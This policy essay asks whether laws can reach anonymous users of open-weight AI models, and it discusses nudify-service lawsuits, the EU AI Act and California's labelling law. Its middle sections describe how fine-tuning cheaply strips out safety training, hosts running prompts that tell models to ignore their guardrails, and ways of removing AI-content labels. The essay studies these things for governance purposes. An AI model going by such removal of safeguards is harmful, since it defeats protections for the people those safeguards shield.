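# The downstream enforcement gap: can rules on deployers reach anonymous users of open-weight AI models?

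## The argument and its premises

The downstream enforcement gap is an argument about who should carry legal duties when anyone can download an AI model. A law against some harmful use of AI normally binds whoever uses the model, and a regulator can enforce it only against users it can find. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it at home, with no account and no further contact with the company that made it. The argument's conclusion is that rules on users will miss many of the people who worry lawmakers most, so lawmakers have to regulate the model's maker before the model is public. "Downstream enforcement gap" is a label for this reasoning, not an established term, and writers on AI policy tend to make parts of the argument under other names.

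### From developer to deployer

An AI model's weights are the trained numbers that determine what it outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", trains the model and decides whether to release it. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for download, with or without the code and training data.

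Several parties may stand between that developer and the model's use. A download site such as Hugging Face stores and distributes the files. A modifier changes the model, usually by fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of new data), and may publish the altered version. A cloud host rents computers to people whose own machines are too weak. The deployer, at the end of the chain, runs the model for some purpose and could be a hospital, a start-up or a teenager with a good graphics card. One person can fill more than one of these roles. Download sites and cloud hosts are intermediaries, a term that also covers payment processors, app stores and any other business a deployer depends on. Where a few identifiable businesses serve many deployers, they form a chokepoint, because a regulator who can bind those businesses can stop many of the deployers.

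When a developer serves a model from its own computers, it handles every request. It can ask customers who they are, log and filter what they type, close accounts and quickly replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has also published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have asked for the files to be taken down and offered a better version, but it could not have made people who already had the files switch.

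Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once a model has been downloaded, its developer can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases models openly, so the admission comes partly from a company with a commercial interest in open release.

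### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A rule on use works only if the authorities can identify an offender, reach that person and impose a penalty that costs more than the offence brought in.
2. A person who runs downloaded weights leaves the developer no record of use.
3. A developer cannot undo a release, and users can remove the safeguards it built in.
4. The people likeliest to abuse a model are also the hardest to identify and reach.
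5. The developer is identifiable and controls whether the release happens at all.
6. The law must therefore impose pre-release duties: obligations that a developer has to meet before publishing weights, such as testing for dangerous capabilities.

Even if all the premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion. They show that a duty on the developer would catch some harm that duties on deployers miss, but not that regulating the developer is the only way to catch it. Proposals to target intermediaries are attempts to find another way. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants pre-release review but also thinks that a ban could reach download sites and cloud companies. He thinks the real enforcement problem is facilities, companies and customers outside the country's jurisdiction. That could include the developer, who may be identifiable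 but still outside that jurisdiction.

The argument also applies only to some deployers. A bank that runs an open-weight model in its call centre has an address, assets and a licence it could lose, so a regulator can deal with it like any other bank.

Some critics think it is unfair to shift responsibility upstream to developers. *Responsibility follows control* holds that developers should answer for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. A defender of the enforcement-gap argument can accept this division and still object that nobody can find the users who deserve the penalty.

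### Why the threat of a penalty can fail

The theory behind the opening premise is forty years old and is not about AI. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, Shavell (1983) asked when a society should control risk by letting victims sue and when it should set safety rules in advance. He identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. The case for relying on lawsuits is weaker when injurers could not pay or might escape suit.

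A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts this into mathematics. A party spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident, which would do harm *h*. Society does best when the party minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

But the party looks only at what it expects to pay. If *q* is the chance that someone sues and *y* is everything the party owns, it minimises

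x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the two amounts, since a court cannot collect more than the party has. The two sums match only if a suit is certain and the party's assets cover the harm. Otherwise the party takes too little care.

Shavell wrote about accidents, but the same arithmetic applies to deliberate abuse, with a fine in place of the harm. Suppose an operator earns $50,000 from an abusive service. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 2 percent, the expected fine is $20,000, so the service is still profitable. A legislature could raise the fine above $2.5 million, or the police could raise the detection rate above 5 percent. Either change would make the expected fine exceed the earnings for an operator rich enough to pay it.

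Now suppose that the operator owns only $30,000 and has moved the $50,000 somewhere no court can reach. The expected loss falls to 2 percent of $30,000, or $600. Raising the fine doesn't change this, because the court can collect only $30,000. Even certain punishment wouldn't deter the operator, who would lose $30,000 but keep the $50,000 gain. If the court could seize the earnings as well, it would take $80,000, and certain punishment would then deter. The example also leaves out prison, which can deter people without assets, though the police still have to find them first.

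Shavell shows that regulation works better than liability when the chance of a lawsuit or the party's wealth is low enough. By regulation he means a standard that a party must meet before it may engage in an activity. Because the regulator cannot see how much risk each party poses, it sets one standard for everyone, which makes safer parties spend too much on precautions and lets more dangerous ones spend too little. He therefore finds that a moderate standard combined with liability usually works better than either alone, except where the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to add anything.

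His model compares two ways of controlling the same party, so the enforcement-gap argument needs a step that he does not supply. Checking a home user's precautions before the model runs is at least as hard as finding that user afterwards. The argument therefore applies the standard to the developer, who can be made to meet it before release. This works only if the developer's pre-release measures remain effective once strangers are running the model.

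### What survives a download

Unrecorded use is difficult to count, but *Silent Brothers*, a scan by the security researchers at SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys, provides a partial measure. Over 293 days, the scan found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that answered requests from the public internet through Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. By default, Ollama answers only the machine it is installed on, so the scan missed everyone who had not changed that setting. At least 201 of the computers ran standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety guardrails.

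SentinelLABS describe nearly one-fifth of this infrastructure as anonymous, meaning that the researchers could not determine the type of network the hosts were on. This is a rough measure of anonymity, because knowing that a machine is on a home broadband line does not reveal its owner either. But an internet provider may be able to name a subscriber whom a scanner cannot, and about a third of the machines were hosted by the largest cloud companies, which can switch them off. The premise about records is therefore sound if it refers to what the developer knows, but weaker as a claim about what anyone could find out.

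The evidence that users can strip out safeguards is much firmer. Developers often supply a filter that blocks harmful requests, but it is a separate program that the user can leave off. Training a model to refuse puts the safeguard into the weights, where fine-tuning can undo it. Papers proposing tamper-resistant models often report that the models withstand thousands of hostile training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack the same defences, the best last for several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each step being one small update to the weights. Modifiers have already published thousands of text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

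A developer can take a longer-lasting precaution by filtering the training data so that the model never learns a dangerous subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which such filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. This is probably the best technical evidence for the enforcement-gap argument, because only the original developer can filter the data, and it must do so long before release.

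Filtering still has limits. Casper and colleagues find it more durable for whole scientific fields than for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when a user supplied a textbook containing the answers. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. Nobody can recall existing copies, but the UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread and that a safer replacement can make the original obsolete sooner.

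The claim that the likeliest abusers are the hardest to reach rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A person planning something illegal has good reason to prefer a tool that keeps no logs. But Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the most powerful models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. If an abuser has to rent that computing power, the supplier may know who is paying. The claim applies far better to small image models run on home computers.

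### Acting before release

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make the fullest early case for government action before a model is released. They stress that publication has no "undo" function. A developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and malicious users have every reason to keep the flawed one. They consider lawsuits flexible and less onerous than regulation, but note that a claimant must prove causation and attribute the harm, which is particularly hard when a malicious actor has intervened between the release and the injury. Because nobody can enforce liability before a release, they conclude that regulation is the only way to enforce compliance at that stage.

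Seger and colleagues' point about malicious actors is easy to misapply because it concerns suits against developers, not deployers. Someone injured by a stranger's altered copy of a model would have to show that the developer's conduct caused the injury, and the stranger's intervention makes that hard. The point therefore weakens the case for upstream liability too. It supports checking models before release, not letting developers release what they like and pay for the damage later.

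Seger and colleagues accept that open release has so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, and they say they do not claim existing models are already too risky. They propose a risk assessment for each highly capable model, not a general ban. Testers would fine-tune the model themselves to see what an abuser could make of it. Some models would fail, "at least initially", and might become safe to publish as defences improve. Governments could back this up with compulsory assessments, access for auditors or licences. Seger and colleagues warn that such rules raise compliance costs, that industry may capture the regulator, and that companies might use safety as a pretext to hold back competitors. They do not reject liability or openness.

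### Modifiers and the converse problem

Deployers may be able to evade rules on use, and people who modify a model can also defeat rules on its developer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine this second problem in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They use "downstream developers" to mean modifiers in a broad sense, including people who build software around a model without changing its weights. Suppose the law requires a developer to train its model to refuse questions about acquiring chemical weapons. If the developer complies and a modifier then trains the refusal away, the dangerous version exists even though the developer has broken no rule.

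Modifiers can also make a model more capable than the one the developer tested. Williams and colleagues draw on work by Davidson and others on ways to improve a finished model. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A pre-release test that ignores such improvements will underestimate the capabilities of the models that end up in circulation.

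Regulating every modifier looks impractical. The paper reports that Hugging Face alone held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones, and modifiers range from individuals and academics to multinationals. A single set of duties would suit few of them and could overwhelm the smallest, so any such law needs a cut-off like the EU's threshold for modifiers. Williams and colleagues also call verifiable cases of concrete harm from modification "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is so hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

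Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers and, where the law regulates developers, a requirement that they reduce the risks from later modification. The developer of a hosted model could do this by restricting what customers may fine-tune. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, calls a duty to prevent modification technically infeasible once a model's weights are public, since the copies run on other people's machines. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore control only what the model learns and whether to publish it. Williams and colleagues would impose targeted duties on modifiers only where a modifier can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Those duties would be as hard to enforce against a modifier who uploads under a false name as against any anonymous deployer.

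## Are deployers out of reach? Legal action against nudify services

A nudify service turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The customer uploads the picture to a website, an app or a Telegram bot, usually gets an image or two free, and pays for more. Many operators hide their names or register companies abroad, so they are a fair test of whether the law can reach the deployers who worry lawmakers most.

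Three kinds of deployer make these images. A commercial service sells them and needs a steady supply of customers. A publisher posts them where others can see them. A home user runs a model on a private computer and shows the results to nobody. Most legal action so far has been against commercial services.

### What the services run on

There is reasonable evidence that nudify services in general use open-weight models, but little that any particular site does. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes the tools as typically built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, image models that anyone can download. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) alleges that nudify sites exploit open-source image models but names no model for any of the 16 sites it covers. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’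 Apps* (2025), which announces a suit over the CrushAI apps, does not identify a model either.

These cases therefore test whether the law can reach operators who hide, whichever model they run. Open weights still matter to the outcome. A developer can close the account of an operator that rents access to a hosted model, but if the operator has its own copy, the authorities have to find some other supplier willing to cut the operator off.

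### San Francisco's lawsuit

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, filed the complaint in August 2024 under California's unfair competition law. He sued five companies and one man by name. Two of the companies had American addresses, in Los Angeles and Santa Fe. The other four named defendants were a British company, two Estonian companies (one with a registered address in Serbia) and a resident of Estonia.

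The city could not identify the operators of six of the 16 sites and sued them as "Doe #1" to "Doe #5". The complaint's figures for the first half of 2024 add up to about 220 million visits, and roughly 115 million of those, or about half, went to these six sites.

In March 2025 the city filed an amended complaint that named the previously unknown owners and added more sites. That June the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced the first settlement, in which Briver, the Santa Fe company, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. By then, ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. The office credited some domain registrars and registries, the businesses that sell and administer web addresses, with helping to take sites down.

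*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) includes an update obtained from City Attorney Chiu in February 2026. The city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit and settled with two, Briver and Richard Tang. It expected default judgments against at least three others: Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs. It was still trying to serve one more, Gaofan Xu. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California".

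That qualification matters because a site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else. Courts grant a default judgment when a defendant fails to respond, so the city may have found an operator and still be far from collecting money from a company in Estonia. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports warnings from legal experts that the litigation could provoke wider First Amendment challenges, and neither a settlement nor a default judgment would resolve those challenges.

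The suit is fairly strong evidence that these operators can be found, but weaker evidence that they can be made to pay. By the deterrence calculation set out earlier, a $100,000 penalty deters only operators who expected to earn less than that. The ban on running new sites may well matter more than the money.

### Operators abroad

Meta knew that the Hong Kong company Joy Timeline HK Limited was behind CrushAI, and sued it there in June 2025. The company had kept placing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram after Meta repeatedly removed them. Meta asked only that the company stop advertising on Meta's platforms, so even a complete victory would leave the apps running.

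It would also leave Meta to deal with the other nudify services. Meta says some advertisers use harmless-looking pictures to get past its filters and register new domain names when it blocks the old ones. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, published by Indicator, which investigates digital deception, found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram between 10 September 2025 and late that year. Traffic to ten leading sites had risen 4 percent in six months.

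Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against the service itself. On 6 August 2025 it opened an investigation into AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd, the British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff (Digital Policy Alert, *Italian Data Protection Authority opened investigation into AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd*). On 1 October it declared the company's handling of personal data unlawful and ordered an immediate limit on processing Italian users' data. *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Chiapparelli, 2025) explains that the authority found Clothoff had not kept children out or stopped users uploading pictures of them. Clothoff had also failed to protect the data of the people in the photographs, and its "Fake" watermark was so faint that users could easily remove it.

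The Garante issued an order against a named company less than two months after opening a case. Nine months later, the Garante (2026) still described the measure as a provisional limitation. Its English-language list of selected announcements includes fines on two other companies in July 2026 but nothing further on Clothoff.

Compliance with British age-check rules is a broader measure of how foreign sites respond to regulation. Since July 2025, the UK has required sites that host pornography to verify that visitors are adults. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that two of the 163 nudify sites it could open from the UK on 1 April 2026 checked ages.

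### Chokepoints downstream of the model

If operators ignore the rules, a government can turn to the businesses they depend on. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford University policy brief, makes the best-known case for doing this instead of restricting the release of weights. It asks policymakers to consider marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models and older tools such as search engines already make possible. The brief found little evidence of marginal risk for most harms. Sexual images were an exception, because open models had already done documented damage.

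Even there, Bommasani and colleagues oppose licensing as the remedy. The licensing proposals of the time applied to models that took enormous computing power to train, and image generators take far less. Liability for whatever others generate would fall most heavily on developers who publish weights, because users can alter their models. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, an AI Snake Oil article by two of the same researchers, gives Civitai as an example of a better target. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had let users offer bounties for the best model to generate pornography of real people.

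There is a practical reason to agree with them about image models. The San Francisco City Attorney points out that old releases and the pornographic versions made from them are still circulating. A pre-release duty imposed now would therefore come years late for this harm.

Many nudify services use outside companies for hosting, content delivery and sign-in. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports a manual review of 85 sites that Lakatos led for Indicator in 2025. Based on the source code, Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them (73 percent), and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. In a larger and more recent survey, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used search engines to find 181 sites, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. That total includes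 visitors to face-swapping and picture-editing sites that people can misuse to make nudes, so not all of them came for that purpose. Cloudflare served 104 of the sites and Vercel served 28.

The trade is also more concentrated than it looks. Registration records did not show the owner's name for 144 of the 181 domains. But the researchers examined 28 busy sites and found matching icons, shared internet addresses and reused contact emails, which showed that many of the sites belonged to the same operators. An investigator who identifies one site's owner may therefore have identified the owner of several.

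Cutting off a supplier works best when the operator cannot easily replace it, but most of these suppliers are easy to replace. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue warns that the web services that create the chokepoints also let operators move quickly, so takedowns achieve little unless several suppliers act together. It found no evidence that the suppliers knew what they were supporting.

Blocking payments looks more promising, because a service that cannot collect money has no reason to exist, but operators have already prepared for this. Some sites display a familiar card checkout but settle the payment in cryptocurrency. At least four of the 28 accept Telegram Stars, a currency that customers buy through Apple's or Google's app store. One large site recruits "dealers" who take customers' cash through personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and pass it on. San Francisco's complaint had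 described dealers on another site two years earlier. It listed cryptocurrency as the only payment method for three of the five anonymous operators it covered. A payment ban would probably drive away the more casual customers but not the committed ones.

App stores are harder to replace, since most people get their phone apps from one of two companies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both stores and found numerous nudify apps in March 2026 but none in June. The stores had evidently acted, though only on the obvious search terms. In July, Tate reported that Chiu had sent both companies cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps (*Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026), eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's.

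MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to supply nudification tools and exposes technology executives to new liability. The Act is coming into force in stages. Only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), so police may not be able to enforce the ban yet. Against an operator in Belize, the ban's main value may be indirect, because hosts and app stores find it much harder to defend serving a plainly illegal product. The same would be true of an EU-wide ban.

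### People who publish the images

A person who publishes a deepfake leaves evidence that a private user does not, because other people see the picture. The victim is often one of them and may have a good idea who made it. Fortune (2024) reports that a juvenile court in southern Spain sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year's probation over fake nudes of their classmates, and that the tool they had used was still online. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan High Court says deepfake porn producer must do jail time* (2023) reports a five-year sentence for a man who made deepfake pornography of 119 people, but does not link his work to an open-weight model.

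Authorities can also take down sites that publish deepfakes. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 sites that showed sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. The sites displayed the images but did not generate them.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 applies the chokepoint idea to platforms. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, without consent, and requires platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The removal duty began in May 2026, after a year for platforms to prepare. A victim can now get a picture taken down without knowing who posted it. But the duty starts only once an image is public and the victim has found it, and it does little about a service that sends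 its output privately to a customer. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found ten nudify services still using large technology platforms two weeks after the Act passed. This is weak evidence of whether the Act works, because the removal duty had not started and was never aimed at the tools.

### Models at home

The home user comes closest to the deployer described in the enforcement-gap argument. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the best indication of how many such users there might be. The researchers collected data on models that Civitai users had tagged "Celebrity" and separately hand-labelled thousands of Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people, which users had downloaded about 15 million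 times since November 2022. Of some 2,000 variants they examined in detail, 96 percent targeted women.

These variants, unlike the nudify sites, have a documented open-weight origin. The numbers don't measure how many people used them or how many images they made, because one person can download dozens of variants and a single download can produce any number of images. The researchers generated no images and judged sexual intent from tags and descriptions, which makers had reason to keep vague because Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people. The count also excludes private copies.

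Most of the variants were on one site, Civitai, which makes it something of a chokepoint, and California has put a duty on download sites. Removing the files would inconvenience people who want a ready-made model of a celebrity, but it would not stop someone who wants a model of a neighbour from making one. Hawkins and colleagues found that making a variant can take as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

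The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced how this works on the message board 4chan. Users follow posted guides, download the tools and generate images on their own machines, where platforms and payment companies largely can't see them do it. But many then become publishers by sharing the images, often through anonymous websites. Some make images on request because other users praise them as "wizards".

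Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in the UK to create, or ask someone to create, a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody else ever sees it. But when someone makes such images on their own device and keeps them private, no complaint, payment or upload alerts the police, who will usually find the images only if they search the device for some other reason. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence aimed at models optimised to produce child abuse images. That could let police act on the model file itself, without having to prove what it made.

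For fake nudes of adults, the deployer nobody can find is usually the one who does the least damage. The person in the picture has been wronged, but the humiliation, blackmail and bullying begin when somebody else sees it. Sexual deepfakes therefore fit the argument's fourth premise rather badly, because a deployer generally has to become visible to do the worst harm.

### Harms that need no customers

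A cyberattack doesn't have that connection. An attacker who wants to shut down a hospital's computers has no need to advertise, collect subscriptions or show anyone what the model produced. The attacker may also need less time. Suppose an operator has a one-in-five chance of being caught each month. A nudify service that stays open for a year has only a 7 percent chance (0.8^12) of avoiding being caught. An attacker who needs a single month has an 80 percent chance, and catching that person afterwards doesn't undo the attack.

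Bommasani and colleagues point to different safeguards for different harms. For biological weapons, they point to a physical chokepoint, because an attacker still has to make the pathogen and companies that sell genetic sequences can screen their customers. For cyberattacks, they rely mainly on defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. They made this argument about cyberattacks in 2023, when models were much weaker than today's, and it depends on defenders installing the fixes in time.

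Some attackers need other businesses. A ransomware gang has to collect its ransom, which gives investigators a payment to follow, and an attacker short of computing power has to rent it. A saboteur with enough hardware of their own doesn't need to collect a payment or rent computing power, so the nudify cases give very little reason to think enforcement would reach such a person.

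## Duties on developers and download sites: the EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act

The authorities may never find a saboteur who runs a model at home, but they can usually find the company that published the model and the site that distributes it. Two laws put duties on those businesses. The EU AI Act binds the developers of general-purpose models and is partly aimed at catastrophic risks. California's AI Transparency Act has the narrower aim of labelling AI-generated media. It binds developers now and will bind download sites from January 2027.

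### What the EU requires before release

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Under the guidelines, whoever develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider, even if the model is free and the developer is based outside the EU.

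A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and give some of it to companies that build on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, with information about the model's design and use, need only have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, neither of which has much to do with misuse. It is also exempt from appointing an EU representative, so a developer of a mid-sized open model outside the EU need not have anyone there for a regulator to contact.

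A developer loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the guidelines treat collecting personal data from people who want access as making money, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. A developer that checks the identity of people downloading its model would therefore have to use that data only for security to keep the exemption.

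The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The exemption mainly relieves developers of paperwork, since publishing a model gives outsiders much of the same information. The Act treats systemic-risk models differently because publication doesn't show that anyone checked whether the model was dangerous.

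For the largest models, the EU has mostly accepted the conclusion of the enforcement-gap argument. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of these models who release them openly to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because misuse is so difficult to monitor afterwards. These duties are unlikely to cover the much smaller image models behind nudify services.

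### Recalling a model that people already have

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a developer. *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model, bring in independent experts and ask for access to the source code. Its strongest powers are in *Article 93*, which lets it request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

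These powers survived the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU had incorporated into the Act by late July 2026.

The EU AI Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems (finished products) but not separately for models. Withdrawal means preventing further supply, and recall means trying to get a product back from its users or disable it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do both within hours.

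The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering it for download and ask other sites and cloud companies to do the same, but this doesn't remove copies already downloaded. Because the definition of recall covers measures "aiming to achieve" a return or shutdown, a developer could arguably comply by making a serious effort, even if thousands of copies kept running.

The power to order a recall is still useful because stopping downloads slows the model's spread, but it cannot make up for a test that the developer should have run before release. The prospect of a large fine also gives a developer with European revenue a reason to test more carefully before publishing.

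### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act can also treat someone who modifies a model as its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission treats exceeding this threshold as a sign that the modifier has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

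The usual estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the weights and a token is a word or part of one. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A modifier would therefore have to use more than 2.1 × 10^24 to become a provider. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens, which is plenty for many purposes, takes 4.2 × 10^18. That is 500,000 times less than the threshold. To reach it, the modifier would need 5 trillion tokens, a third of everything the original developer used.

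Those who modify a model often don't know how much computing power its developer used. If they can't estimate it, Freshfields reports, the threshold becomes a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 79 billion tokens, still nearly 8,000 times as many as in the example fine-tuning run.

The threshold is based on how much effort a modification takes, and removing safeguards takes very little. Nearly everyone who removes them will stay below the threshold, and the few who cross it mostly have to document their changes. The Centre for the Governance of AI's work on downstream developers suggests the rule has the same weakness for capabilities, which modifications that take little effort can raise considerably.

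A lower threshold would mostly burden modifiers who cooperate, so the Commission's choice is sensible. But it leaves the original developer's tests as the only real check on most altered models.

### California's hidden labels

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) created the AI Transparency Act, which applied to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their developers had to put a hidden label in every image, video or audio clip the system created. The label gave the developer's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Text needed no label. The label lets a person or platform with the right tool recognise a fake, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making one.

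Labels can be fragile. TechInformed, a technology news site, notes that users can remove the metadata of the leading labelling standard, although an invisible watermark may let someone recover the record later. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, points out that even cropping a picture breaks the cryptographic link between the file and its label. Users of an open-weight model also control the software that applies the label, so they can skip that step.

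Senate Bill 942 dealt with this through licences. Developers had to require licensees by contract to keep the labelling function. If a developer knew that a licensee had disabled the function, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The legislature was already rewriting the Act when it took effect on 2 August 2026.

### The dispute over revocation

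An early draft of the rewrite, Senate Bill 1000, cut the deadline for revocation to 48 hours, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1000 (Becker)*. The 9 June version allowed 72 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes two other changes in that version. Developers would have to act only against an "identifiable" licensee, and they would have no duty to monitor or investigate what licensees did.

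Later in June, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, the maker of Flux, in objecting to the revocation rule. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that programmers rely on this when they build on one another's work. If a developer could withdraw permission, they said, everyone further down the chain would be less secure. The coalition thought the rule unnecessary because the law already covered people who modify and deploy AI systems. It proposed that developers should only have to describe good practice to users in a model's documentation, as an EU code on labelling allows.

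Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, rejected nearly all of this in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026). He argued that the dispute was moot because no widely used generative AI system is free software in the full sense. GitHub hadn't named any system whose distribution the law would prevent.

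He also responded to concerns about the licences. Permissive licences such as MIT cannot be revoked, but they let a distributor add terms, including one that meets California's requirements. The GPL, which requires people who pass on a program to do so under the same licence, already ends automatically for anyone who breaks its conditions. It also forbids distribution by anyone who cannot obey both the licence and the law.

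Kühn's argument is persuasive for future releases, since a developer can choose different terms for its next model, but less so for models already in circulation. A developer that published weights under an irrevocable licence can't withdraw that permission, whether or not the weights deserve to be called free software. Some versions of Flux are available under such licences.

### What a licence can do

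The argument over revocation matters only if losing a licence affects the person who loses it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, a page describing the model, but only 21.2 percent had a use policy that listed forbidden uses, and 61.4 percent came with permissive open-source licences, which generally allow any use. Alibaba's Qwen models, nearly a fifth of the sample, had a usage policy that their cards and licences didn't mention.

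Even a clear prohibition may be hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are often reluctant to bind people to terms they could have found only by following a link. An open-source licence is also a copyright licence, and copyright requires a human author, so it may not protect model weights. If it doesn't, revoking the licence withdraws a permission the user may never have needed. California's law partly avoids this problem by ordering the licensee to stop using the model, which makes continued use a breach of state law however a court rules on copyright.

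Even if a developer learns of a breach, it may have no practical remedy. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Meta had grounds to complain but could not switch the models off.

Licences do little to restrain anonymous abusers and work better on people who want to obey them. A hospital's lawyers will read the terms, and a company planning to sell a product won't want to build it on a model it has no right to use. Chae and colleagues suggest that download sites could also use breaches as grounds for removing models, which doesn't require the developer to win a lawsuit.

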